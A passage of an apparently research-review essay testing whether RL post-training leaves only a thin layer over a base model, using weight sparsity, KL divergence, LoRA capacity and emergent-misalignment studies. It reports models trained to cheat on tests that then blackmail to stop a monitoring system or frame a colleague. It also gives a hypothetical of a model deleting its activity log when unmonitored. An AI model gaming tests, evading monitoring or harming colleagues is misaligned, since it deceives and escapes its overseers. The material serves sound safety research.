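Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids that problem. In a run by Zhu and colleagues, the share of changed weights grew between steps 240 and 1,200. Wu and colleagues also saw this share grow in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while their accuracy rose and fell.

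Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run and found that the share of unchanged weights fell slowly and seemed to level off at around 80 per cent. They suggest that training length affects this share mainly early in training, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME and still had 86.0 per cent of its weights unchanged. They acknowledge that all the models they studied might be undertrained, but think this is unlikely.

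The PRIME run was short, though, at about 400 steps, as the paper's own comparison with R1-Zero shows. Rounding would also produce a slowing decline in sparsity. The table gives the chance that a weight near 0.02 still has its original bf16 value if each step is as large as the learning rate and equally likely to go up or down.

| Steps | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000003 |
|---|---|---|
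| 400 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 3,000 | 73% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 16% |

The chance that a parameter stays unchanged keeps falling as training continues, but ever more slowly, so it can seem to have levelled off in a short run. Cutting the learning rate to a third has the same effect as cutting the number of steps to a ninth, so a long run at a low rate can leave more parameters unchanged than a short run at a higher one. A low rate doesn't explain R1-Zero, though, because DeepSeek's later paper on the model, published in Nature in 2025, gives its learning rate as 0.000003, six times PRIME's.

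R1-Zero's 86.0 per cent may depend partly on the tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Mukherjee and colleagues recounted other models with a nearly exact test, but not R1-Zero, so its exact figure could be much lower.

The tolerance can't explain the high share of unchanged weights in UloRL, a model with 30 billion parameters, because 91.7 per cent of its weights are unchanged even in the exact test. Its size may be part of the reason. After DPO, 76.0 per cent of weights were unchanged in the 8B version of Tülu 3 and 87.6 per cent in the 70B version. But larger models don't always have a higher share of unchanged weights. In the Polaris project, the share was 79.3 per cent for the 4B model and only 61.7 per cent for the 7B model, though the two started from different models.

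R1-Zero and UloRL are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Many of their weights therefore get a gradient from only a fraction of the training text, which may leave more of them unchanged. None of these comparisons separates the effect of size from the effects of learning rate and design.

### Small steps can add up

The theory described earlier limits the KL divergence of a single RL step, but barely constrains the total after thousands of steps. For small changes to the weights, KL grows with the square of the change, so moving twice as far in the same direction gives four times the KL. The total therefore depends on how consistently the steps move the weights in the same direction.

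Suppose a model takes 3,000 steps, each with a KL of 0.0001 nats. If the steps point in unrelated directions, their KLs add up to 0.3 nats. If they all point the same way, the total is 3,000² × 0.0001, or 900 nats. The approximation would fail long before that, so 900 isn't a prediction, but the calculation shows that a tight limit on each step allows almost any total.

Real runs probably fall somewhere in between. If c is the average alignment between pairs of steps, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the same approximation gives

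total KL ≈ 0.0001 × (3,000 + 3,000 × 2,999 × c).

| Average alignment | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 900 |

An average alignment c of 0.001 quadruples the total. *Do We Need Adam?* found that RL gradients barely line up with the running average of earlier ones, which suggests that c is small. But that measurement compares each gradient mainly with recent ones, so it could easily miss a slight drift that lasts for the whole run.

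A KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference model, so it could limit the total drift. But ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a more recent copy of the model, and the penalty then measures distance only from that copy. If a model moves 0.1 nats from the first reference and another 0.1 nats from the second in the same direction, it ends up about 0.4 nats from where it began, because KL grows roughly with the square of the size of the change.

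Hard tasks can require a large change however carefully the model is trained. If a model initially solves a problem with probability p, making it perfectly reliable on that problem requires a reverse KL from the starting model of at least ln(1/p), as shown earlier. The formula for imperfect accuracy gives the smallest change needed for it to succeed half the time.

| Starting success rate | Lowest KL for 50% success | Lowest KL for perfect success |
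|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

If forgetting grows with distance from the starting model, a model should lose more of its earlier abilities when it learns harder tasks. That would fit the forgetting that Luo and colleagues saw on tasks where the correct answers were improbable at the start.

Large changes of this kind are easy to overlook when researchers report KL per token. A total of 13.8 nats over a 10,000-token answer averages only about 0.0014 nats per token.

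RL is also unlikely to learn a one-in-a-million solution directly. With a group of 16 answers per question, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success, and the rest would provide no reward signal. The model would first have to learn from easier problems until it could sometimes solve the hard one. Those intermediate steps make the solution easier to find, but leave it at least 13.8 nats from the original model.

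### How much information the reward supplies

Some of the best evidence that RL makes a simple change comes from LoRA adapters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each and adds their product to the frozen matrix. It therefore trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that, in RL on mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-1 adapter for the whole model reached the same peak accuracy as full training. The adapter has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04 per cent of the model's total. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a larger, harder dataset, adapters of different ranks and full training had nearly identical learning curves, and both approaches taught the model to backtrack and check its own work. The adapters needed a learning rate about ten times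 higher than full training and did much worse when restricted to the attention layers. In SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity.

The proposed explanation is that RL gives the model very little information to store. In policy gradient methods such as GRPO, the reward affects the weights only through each answer's advantage, so a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer.

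A pass-or-fail grade on an answer provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a more predictable outcome provides less information. At a success rate of 99 per cent, each grade provides about 0.08 bits, and at one success in 1,000, it provides about 0.01 bits.

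Thinking Machines Lab's run on competition mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps produced 5.3 million answers. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives a rough idea of the adapter that longer runs would need:

| Answers | Most the rewards can supply | Parameters needed to store it | LoRA rank for an 8B model |
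|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 40 kilobytes | 160,000 | 1 |
| 5.3 million | 0.67 megabytes | 2.7 million | 1 |
| 100 million | 12.5 megabytes | 50 million | about 17 |
| 1 billion | 125 megabytes | 500 million | about 170 |

By this estimate, a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters could hold everything R1-Zero learned from its rewards. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results. A run of a billion answers could supply more information than such a small adapter can hold. If each answer had 10,000 tokens, the run would cover 10 trillion tokens, the amount Oxford Martin estimates GPT-4 was pretrained on. At roughly 3 bits per token, pretraining on that much text could supply about 30,000 times as much information as the run's rewards.

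RL changed about 94 billion of R1-Zero's stored weights, or roughly 18,000 for every bit of information its rewards could have supplied. The changes therefore can't all encode separate information from the rewards. Many are probably redundant or come from noise.

### Very small adapters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave each adapter a few trainable numbers and shared them across layers. Each number multiplies a fixed random mixture of the weight matrix's strongest directions. Training 13 such numbers with GRPO raised the GSM8K accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 76 to 91 per cent. SFT with the same adapter reached 83 per cent.

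Some of this gain may come from formatting. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model's GSM8K score is 88.2 per cent under a different test setup. Harder problems are a better test. These are average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, after training on difficult competition problems:

| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
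| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training just 196 parameters gave the model that had already learned to follow instructions 87 per cent of the gain from full training. The mathematics model got only 29 per cent of its gain with 196 parameters and 80 per cent with 100,352. RL seems to need more trainable parameters when the model has more to learn, though 100,352 is still a tiny number. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 per cent of their best performance.

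A small adapter can also copy at least some of what full RL has learned. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training an adapter to imitate an RL model's probabilities on 100 problems. The adapter matched the RL model's accuracy on two mathematics tests in all four pairs of models. It had at most 0.49 per cent as many trainable parameters as the base model. The paper concludes that RL selects among things the model can already do. Matching accuracy on two tests doesn't show that the adapter copied the rest of the RL model's behaviour.

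The bit count limits how much a model can learn about what its developers reward, but learning something simple can still change almost everything it does. Telling a model to answer in Spanish instead of English takes one bit and changes every word. Similarly, changing one of the 13 numbers alters weights throughout the network.

The limit of one bit per attempt also has exceptions, since graded scores, feedback on each step and a teacher's probabilities can all supply more. RL can also reach very high skill with little information per attempt, as DeepMind's Atari and Go programs showed. The Oxford Martin analysis suggests that long RL training may produce narrower progress, with large gains on the tasks developers train for and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere.

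### Does long training reach new solutions?

The ProRL team argued in 2025 that RL can teach a model solutions it didn't have before. They reported tasks on which the starting model never gave a correct answer, however many times they sampled it, while the trained model solved every problem. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, made a broader comparison and found less support for this claim.

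Both studies count how many questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it could in principle produce any solution. But a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem would fail all 8,192 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time. A solution can therefore be called "new" only relative to a certain number of attempts.

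*The Invisible Leash* compares ProRL v2 with its starting model on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 questions, and neither solved 793. ProRL v2 solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

Random luck on rarely solved questions should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't account for such a large imbalance. But the starting model already solved three-quarters of the questions, which left many more to lose than to gain. The picture changes when each count is a share of the questions available:

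| Subject | Gained, of those the starting model failed | Lost, of those it solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 of 136 (6.6%) | 62 of 1,411 (4.4%) |
| Other | 39 of 705 (5.5%) | 113 of 1,152 (9.8%) |

In mathematics, then, ProRL v2 solved a larger share of the questions that had been out of reach than it lost of the others.

On some tasks, RL raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but not the share solved after many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of problems at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent at the first attempt and the starting model solved 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40 per cent and ProRL 30 per cent. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring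 task, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem when a model gets thousands of attempts at each question. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 99.97 per cent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts on AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3 per cent, a difference of three problems. RL had also made the model's final answers much less varied, so it may have solved fewer problems because it lost some real methods or just because it guessed less widely.

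Results at 256 attempts are better evidence of narrowing, because guessing has less influence there. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The share of OlympiadBench competition problems it solved at least once fell from 88.0 to 79.7 per cent. Compared with its starting point, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. A separate experiment trained one model on the same dataset with either SFT or DAPO. SFT matched or increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. RL can preserve a model's accuracy on other subjects and still narrow the range of solutions it finds.

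Later work supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 29 school-maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Most of the improvement from short RL came from better formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly. The problems were easy, so the results provide little evidence about what long RL can do with hard ones.

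*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* proves, in a simplified setting, that RL can teach a skill the base model lacks. The paper treats reasoning as finding a path through a network of points. A model trained with SFT only on shortest paths never learns to recover efficiently from a dead end, but RL can teach it to do so with a reward only for reaching the goal. This shows that rewarding outcomes can do more than make a model favor solutions it already has. The RL model's reasoning can then be used to teach a base model to backtrack, so RL isn't the only way to learn the skill.

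Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise argues that scaling up RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra computation at the time of use would have made possible, though it describes the available data on RL scaling as thin. Long RL probably makes many existing solutions far more reliable, loses some rare ones and occasionally reaches new ones, and the balance depends on the task and the training.

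### RL compute in current models

The share of compute that goes into RL varies widely. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, pretraining took most of the computing time, and SFT, DPO and RL together took about nine days. By contrast, the agency Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining for Composer 1.5, a programming model from the code-editor company Cursor. It also reports that Cursor started from the same pretrained model as the previous version and scaled RL 20 times further.

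OpenAI argued in 2022 that post-training could teach a model little because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data. That argument doesn't apply to a model for which RL makes up a large share of the training compute. But more compute doesn't necessarily mean the model learns from more information, because RL uses much of its compute to generate long answers that each receive a single score.

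Further RL can improve models that have already had a lot of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes RL on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive RL for programming. Its score rose from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode, a test of realistic software changes, and from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent on the very difficult Terminal-Bench 4. The earlier training had therefore not exhausted what RL could add, but these gains don't show whether the model could already have solved the extra tasks with more attempts.

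RL's share of compute won't necessarily keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining should get the largest share of a fixed budget, and the best share for RL rises and then falls as the budget grows. Developers may choose differently, especially when they can start from someone else's pretrained model. Cursor built *Composer 2.5* on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, but says it is also training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

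There seem to be no public measurements of how many weights RL changed in Composer or SWE-2, how far their outputs moved from the starting model's, or what they forgot. Outside researchers would struggle to train comparable models and measure these things themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming too expensive for many of them, much as pretraining had become by early 2023.

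Cursor could easily compare its trained weights with the open checkpoint it started from, because it has both. For now, the best public data on how many weights change in long RL runs come from R1-Zero, which is very large but lacks an exact count, and ProRL, which has an exact count but only 1.5 billion parameters.

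## Does the evidence support the thin-layer claim?

Sparse updates, low forgetting and small KL divergences show how far RL moves a model. The thin-layer claim is about what remains underneath, and it takes an argument to get from one to the other. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. RL changes few of a model's weights.
2. A change to few weights is a small change in what the model does.
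3. A model that keeps its earlier abilities is still intact underneath.
4. Low KL divergence means that training only reweighted responses the model could already give.
5. All this still holds when RL uses very large amounts of compute.

If all five are true, the trained behaviour looks like a thin layer over an intact base model.

Researchers usually defend only part of this argument. Vergara-Browne and colleagues combine the first two premises in a "parametric view", on which adapting a model is superficial because only a few of its parameters need to change. Shenfeld and colleagues come close to the fourth premise when they write that RL limits learning to outputs that already had "non-negligible probability", though they use this to explain low forgetting. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, come closest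 to the conclusion. They found that fine-tuning small artificial models typically adds a minimal "wrapper" to existing capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified".

Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because long RL keeps improving reasoning. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) also object, arguing in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that safety training not only adds refusals on top of a model but also reorganizes how it produces harmful text.

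The first premise is only roughly true. RL usually changes fewer stored values than SFT, but rounding and low learning rates account for much of the difference. The second premise has bigger problems.

### Small updates with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security holes and finding that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the effect disappears when the training data presents the same code as material for a security course.

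Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The resulting model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries far less information than a set of example answers, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

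A few dozen training steps can be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Training lasted 24 steps, about one pass through the problems, and by the end the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

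Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to the training problems. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking the rules to gain a larger role. An automated auditor also held conversations designed to bring out misconduct. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to. The cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures.

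Adding a short statement to the training prompt, saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, prevented most of this. The models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that hadn't. The runs with and without the statement used the same problems, RL method and number of steps, so the amount of training doesn't show how broadly behaviour will change.

The effect varies widely between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute ran similar experiments on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, which had learned about the cheats from synthetic documents, framed its colleague in 65 per cent of tests. But GPT-OSS-120B hardly became more misaligned after learning to cheat from hints in its prompt. Jose and Stastny also report that the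 institute's team found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. So RL on a narrow task doesn't always have broad effects, but the second premise fails if it sometimes does.

Jose and Stastny used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, far above the usual rate for full RL, so the change in the weights may have been more than tiny even after only 24 steps. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the capacity of the update directly, though with SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. They asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code, sampled 800 answers and had another language model judge them.

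| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Misaligned, among coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The rank-1 adapter had 1/64 as many trainable parameters as the largest adapter but produced eight times as many misaligned answers. Models with larger adapters answered in code more often, which explains part of the fall in the first column, but the misalignment rate among prose answers also fell. In separate runs that trained every weight, only 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned.

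Drake and Eberstadt think a rank-1 adapter has too little capacity to learn a special-purpose way to write insecure code. They think training instead strengthens a general misaligned persona that the model already represents, because this persona is fairly good at producing such code. With a larger update, the model could learn the narrow task without relying on the persona.

The results depend on the model and the data, so they do not show that smaller updates generally have broader effects. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates of misaligned answers at every rank. When the training data was bad medical advice, training every weight of the 32-billion-parameter model made about 22 per cent of its answers misaligned. This variation makes it hard to infer the effect of an update from its size.

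A low-rank adapter can also alter almost every entry in the matrices it modifies, so rank doesn't show what happens when only a few weights change. Orgad and colleagues tested this by setting selected weights to zero. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers, which estimates how much harder those answers would be to produce without that weight. They kept the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and, among the rest, zeroed those most important for harmful answers.

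Removing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters) greatly reduced harmful answers, even when researchers used known ways around the model's safeguards. Most other abilities survived, though the model followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Weights chosen for their role in writing malware also mattered for hate speech and other kinds of harm. Removing a random set of weights of similar size didn't have the same effect.

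Orgad and colleagues selected these weights for their influence, so an RL update to the same number of weights might have much less effect. But changing one in every 100,000 weights can alter a broad kind of behaviour.

### Keeping a skill and keeping a disposition

A skill is something a model can do when asked in a suitable way, while a disposition is what it tends to do when nobody has told it how to behave. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on a chemistry test both before and after RL, but it used to admit its mistakes to users nine times in ten and now does so one time in ten. The model would be much less trustworthy, with no change in its test score.

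Thede and colleagues measured models' knowledge and skills separately from their dispositions, and found that the two can change by very different amounts. After SFT on legal data, Llama models lost an average of 4.3 per cent of their performance on tests of knowledge and skills. Their answers covered 14.1 per cent less of the relevant information, and their use of formatting such as lists and tables fell by 41.3 per cent. Formatting is a trivial disposition, but a test of factual knowledge would be no better at detecting a change in honesty than a change in formatting.

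The pruning experiments separate skills from dispositions more clearly. After Orgad and colleagues removed the selected weights, the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, but were much less likely to use that knowledge to cause harm.

So the third premise is reasonable if "intact" means that particular skills still work, and the low forgetting in short RL runs is good evidence that they do.

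It's less clear what it would mean for a base model's dispositions to stay intact, because it has no single way of behaving. It will continue a swindler's letter in the character of a swindler and a hospital leaflet in the character of a nurse. To show that these tendencies survived RL, researchers would have to check whether each kind of text still brings out the same character, which the usual tests of forgetting don't do.

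### What a low average KL can hide

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 mentions that nobody is monitoring the model. On those prompts, the starting model deletes its activity log one time in a million. After training it does so 99 per cent of the time, and on every other prompt it behaves exactly as before. If we count only whether the model deletes the log, the reverse KL on the rare prompts is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.000001) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.999999) ≈ 13.6 nats.

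Averaged over all prompts, the KL is only about 0.0014 nats. If a model that used to choose equally often between two harmless phrasings starts choosing one of them 55 per cent of the time on every prompt, its KL is about 0.005 nats. That is nearly four times as large, so by average KL the new phrasing is a bigger change than destroying evidence.

Researchers would also probably miss the rare change. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none that the change affects, and the measured KL would then be zero. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged KL only over prompts from the new task, where such a change might never appear.

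The word "reweighted" in the fourth premise can also describe a larger change than it suggests. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward. Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.04. The multiplier for that behaviour is then e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the behaviour originally occurred one time in a million, its odds under the ideal policy are about 72,000 to 1 in favour.

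The starting model could have given any response that the new policy gives, yet the model now almost always does something it almost never did before. In practice, RL would have to build up to such a behaviour through easier examples, but being restricted to reweighting existing responses doesn't usefully limit how much RL can change the model's behaviour. Even a network with random weights gives every possible text some probability, so by the same standard pretraining is also only reweighting.

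A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent broad changes either. One of the institute's runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had no penalty, and another had a penalty weight of 0.02. Both resulting models framed their colleague in 18 per cent of tests.

A better version of the fourth premise is that RL mostly strengthens patterns that a model already represents internally. Emergent misalignment supports this version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, found before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking activity along these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

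Two other studies point the same way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model's activity on a set of questions to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. Replacing the contributions of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misalignment more than doing the same for random heads.

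These results suggest that the pretrained model is very important, but they don't show that training has only a small effect. If a model already represents a misaligned persona, a small update may be enough to bring out that persona across many subjects.

As for the fifth premise, the longest public runs changed more weights than short ones and occasionally reached solutions that the starting model hadn't found in thousands of attempts. Most misalignment experiments were short. Nobody seems to have published data on how dispositions change over a very long RL run, so we don't know whether such a run would entrench a misaligned persona or gradually replace it.

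### The strongest case for a thin layer

The best evidence for the claim comes from experiments in which researchers could find the old capability inside the trained model. In one, Jain and colleagues used a transformer with a program for counting one letter built into its weights, so they knew exactly how it worked. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

Suppose the old letter is A and the new one is B, and every training string has two more Bs than As. The model can get every example right by counting the As, as before, and adding 2. For a string with three As and five Bs, this gives the correct answer of 5. The model would seem to have learned to count Bs when it had only added a step to its old method. Given a new string with three As and three Bs, it would still answer 5 instead of 3.

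Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made minimal changes. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old capability, and a simple readout of the network's activity could still recover the old answer. They saw similar results in models that had learned their abilities from data, including one trained on simple children's stories.

The experiments used SFT on small models, often with a shortcut that the researchers had deliberately put in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* offers evidence from RL. Its method only learns which weights to set to zero within one type of matrix, and leaves the rest unchanged. Full GRPO training did better in small models, but its lead shrank steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models also kept their accuracy on earlier tasks. These results are hard to explain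 unless pretraining had already built much of what the task required.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue in terms of information that a very short program can adapt a pretrained model to some tasks. They don't set a cut-off for how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. They make a good argument that pretraining supplies most of the information behind a skill, but a program that makes a model lie could be just as short as one that makes it better at arithmetic.

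Several studies also report that a little further training brings back behaviour resembling the base model's. These quick reversals seem to support the thin-layer claim, but they happen in the other direction too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and completely removed the misalignment by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. If the behaviour that returns quickly is what lies beneath the later training, then good conduct lay beneath it in this case, even though earlier post-training had produced much of that conduct.

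A fairer test would compare the model with one that never had the behaviour. If both learn it equally fast, the speed shows only that the behaviour is easy to teach. If the model that once had the behaviour learns it much faster, some trace of it probably survived.

Apparent reversals can also come from flaws in the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the recovered model misaligned again.

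### Good conduct would be thin too

The thin-layer argument applies equally to good and bad training, because it relies on counts of weights, test scores and KL, none of which depends on whether the trained behaviour is desirable. Anyone who is reassured that RL on programming tasks can't have done much harm to a model's character must also accept that training it to be honest can't have done much good.

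The claim can also make people too pessimistic. If RL has only a shallow effect, a model that learns to cheat should be easy to correct. Consistent with that prediction, 200 harmless examples restored the misaligned model's good behaviour.

Some good behaviour seems shallow. Jose and Stastny tried to protect Llama 3.3 70B from emergent misalignment by first fine-tuning it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The fine-tuned model argued for this view in debates and expressed more approval of its own cheating than the original model did.

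When RL taught the model that had seen the documents to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had changed what the model said about cheating but had not broken the link between cheating and other misconduct, and may have strengthened it.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents stating that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. After RL, the cheating model appealed to consequences much more often when it answered ethical questions, but the original model did not after the same RL. So training on documents could create a new association that affected later learning, but it failed to override an old one. They used adapters and only one model, and their documents contained far less text than pretraining, so heavier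 training might have overridden the old association. Still, a developer who relied on the model's stated views would have expected the opposite of what happened.

Other training changes the network more deeply. Orgad and colleagues found it easier to remove harmful behaviour without damaging useful abilities in models with safety training than in models that had only been pretrained. In a series of checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B, this removal became gradually easier during post-training, especially after preference optimization. They infer that safety training concentrates the production of harmful text in fewer, more separate weights, though they acknowledge that further training of any kind might contribute.

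The safeguards in these models were still easy to get around, so a deep change can be fragile. If a few prompts defeat a safeguard, that doesn't show that training left the rest of the network unchanged.

### Which reading survives

The evidence supports a weak form of the claim about parameters. RL often changes fewer stored weights than SFT, and a small adapter can reproduce much of what RL adds to reasoning. The first part would be refuted if RL and SFT changed about the same share of weights, by an exact count, when run with the same starting model, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. The second part would be refuted if small adapters stopped matching full RL in very long runs, or matched its test scores but not its behaviour elsewhere.

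The claim that RL barely changes behaviour holds for the prompts researchers measured in some short runs on a single task, but emergent misalignment has already refuted it as a general claim. Even the limited version would be in doubt if a model rewarded for doing its task properly showed large changes after training on unusual prompts unrelated to that task. To test this, researchers would need to report the largest changes as well as the average.

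The mask reading has the least support. In one version, a misaligned model is the base model showing through. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how far fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity back towards the base model and how far towards the misaligned persona. Models fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version all moved back towards the base by about the same amount, whether they had learned secure or insecure code, and some of them gave almost no misaligned answers. Only the adapters trained on insecure code, which produced broad misalignment, moved the model clearly towards the persona.

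This counts against the idea that misconduct is what remains when training wears off. But Drake and Eberstadt also detected the persona in the base model, so this doesn't show that training created it. The results fit better with a network that contains many possible characters than with one that has a single hidden self.

People have disagreed about this since the early days of the shoggoth meme. Lambert's RLHF Book recounts a forum exchange from March 2023 in which one writer asked why there should be a real creature rather than "masks all the way down". Another replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. The network does do the computing, but whatever does it needn't have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does, as does *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, which concludes that the effect of alignment training depends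 partly on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

If the same goals kept reappearing under very different prompts, and in several models with the same base but different post-training, that would be evidence for a hidden agent. The view that training only adds a mask would be much less plausible if a trained disposition held up under unusual prompts and further training, and if the model took as long to relearn its old behaviour as a model that had never behaved that way took to learn it.
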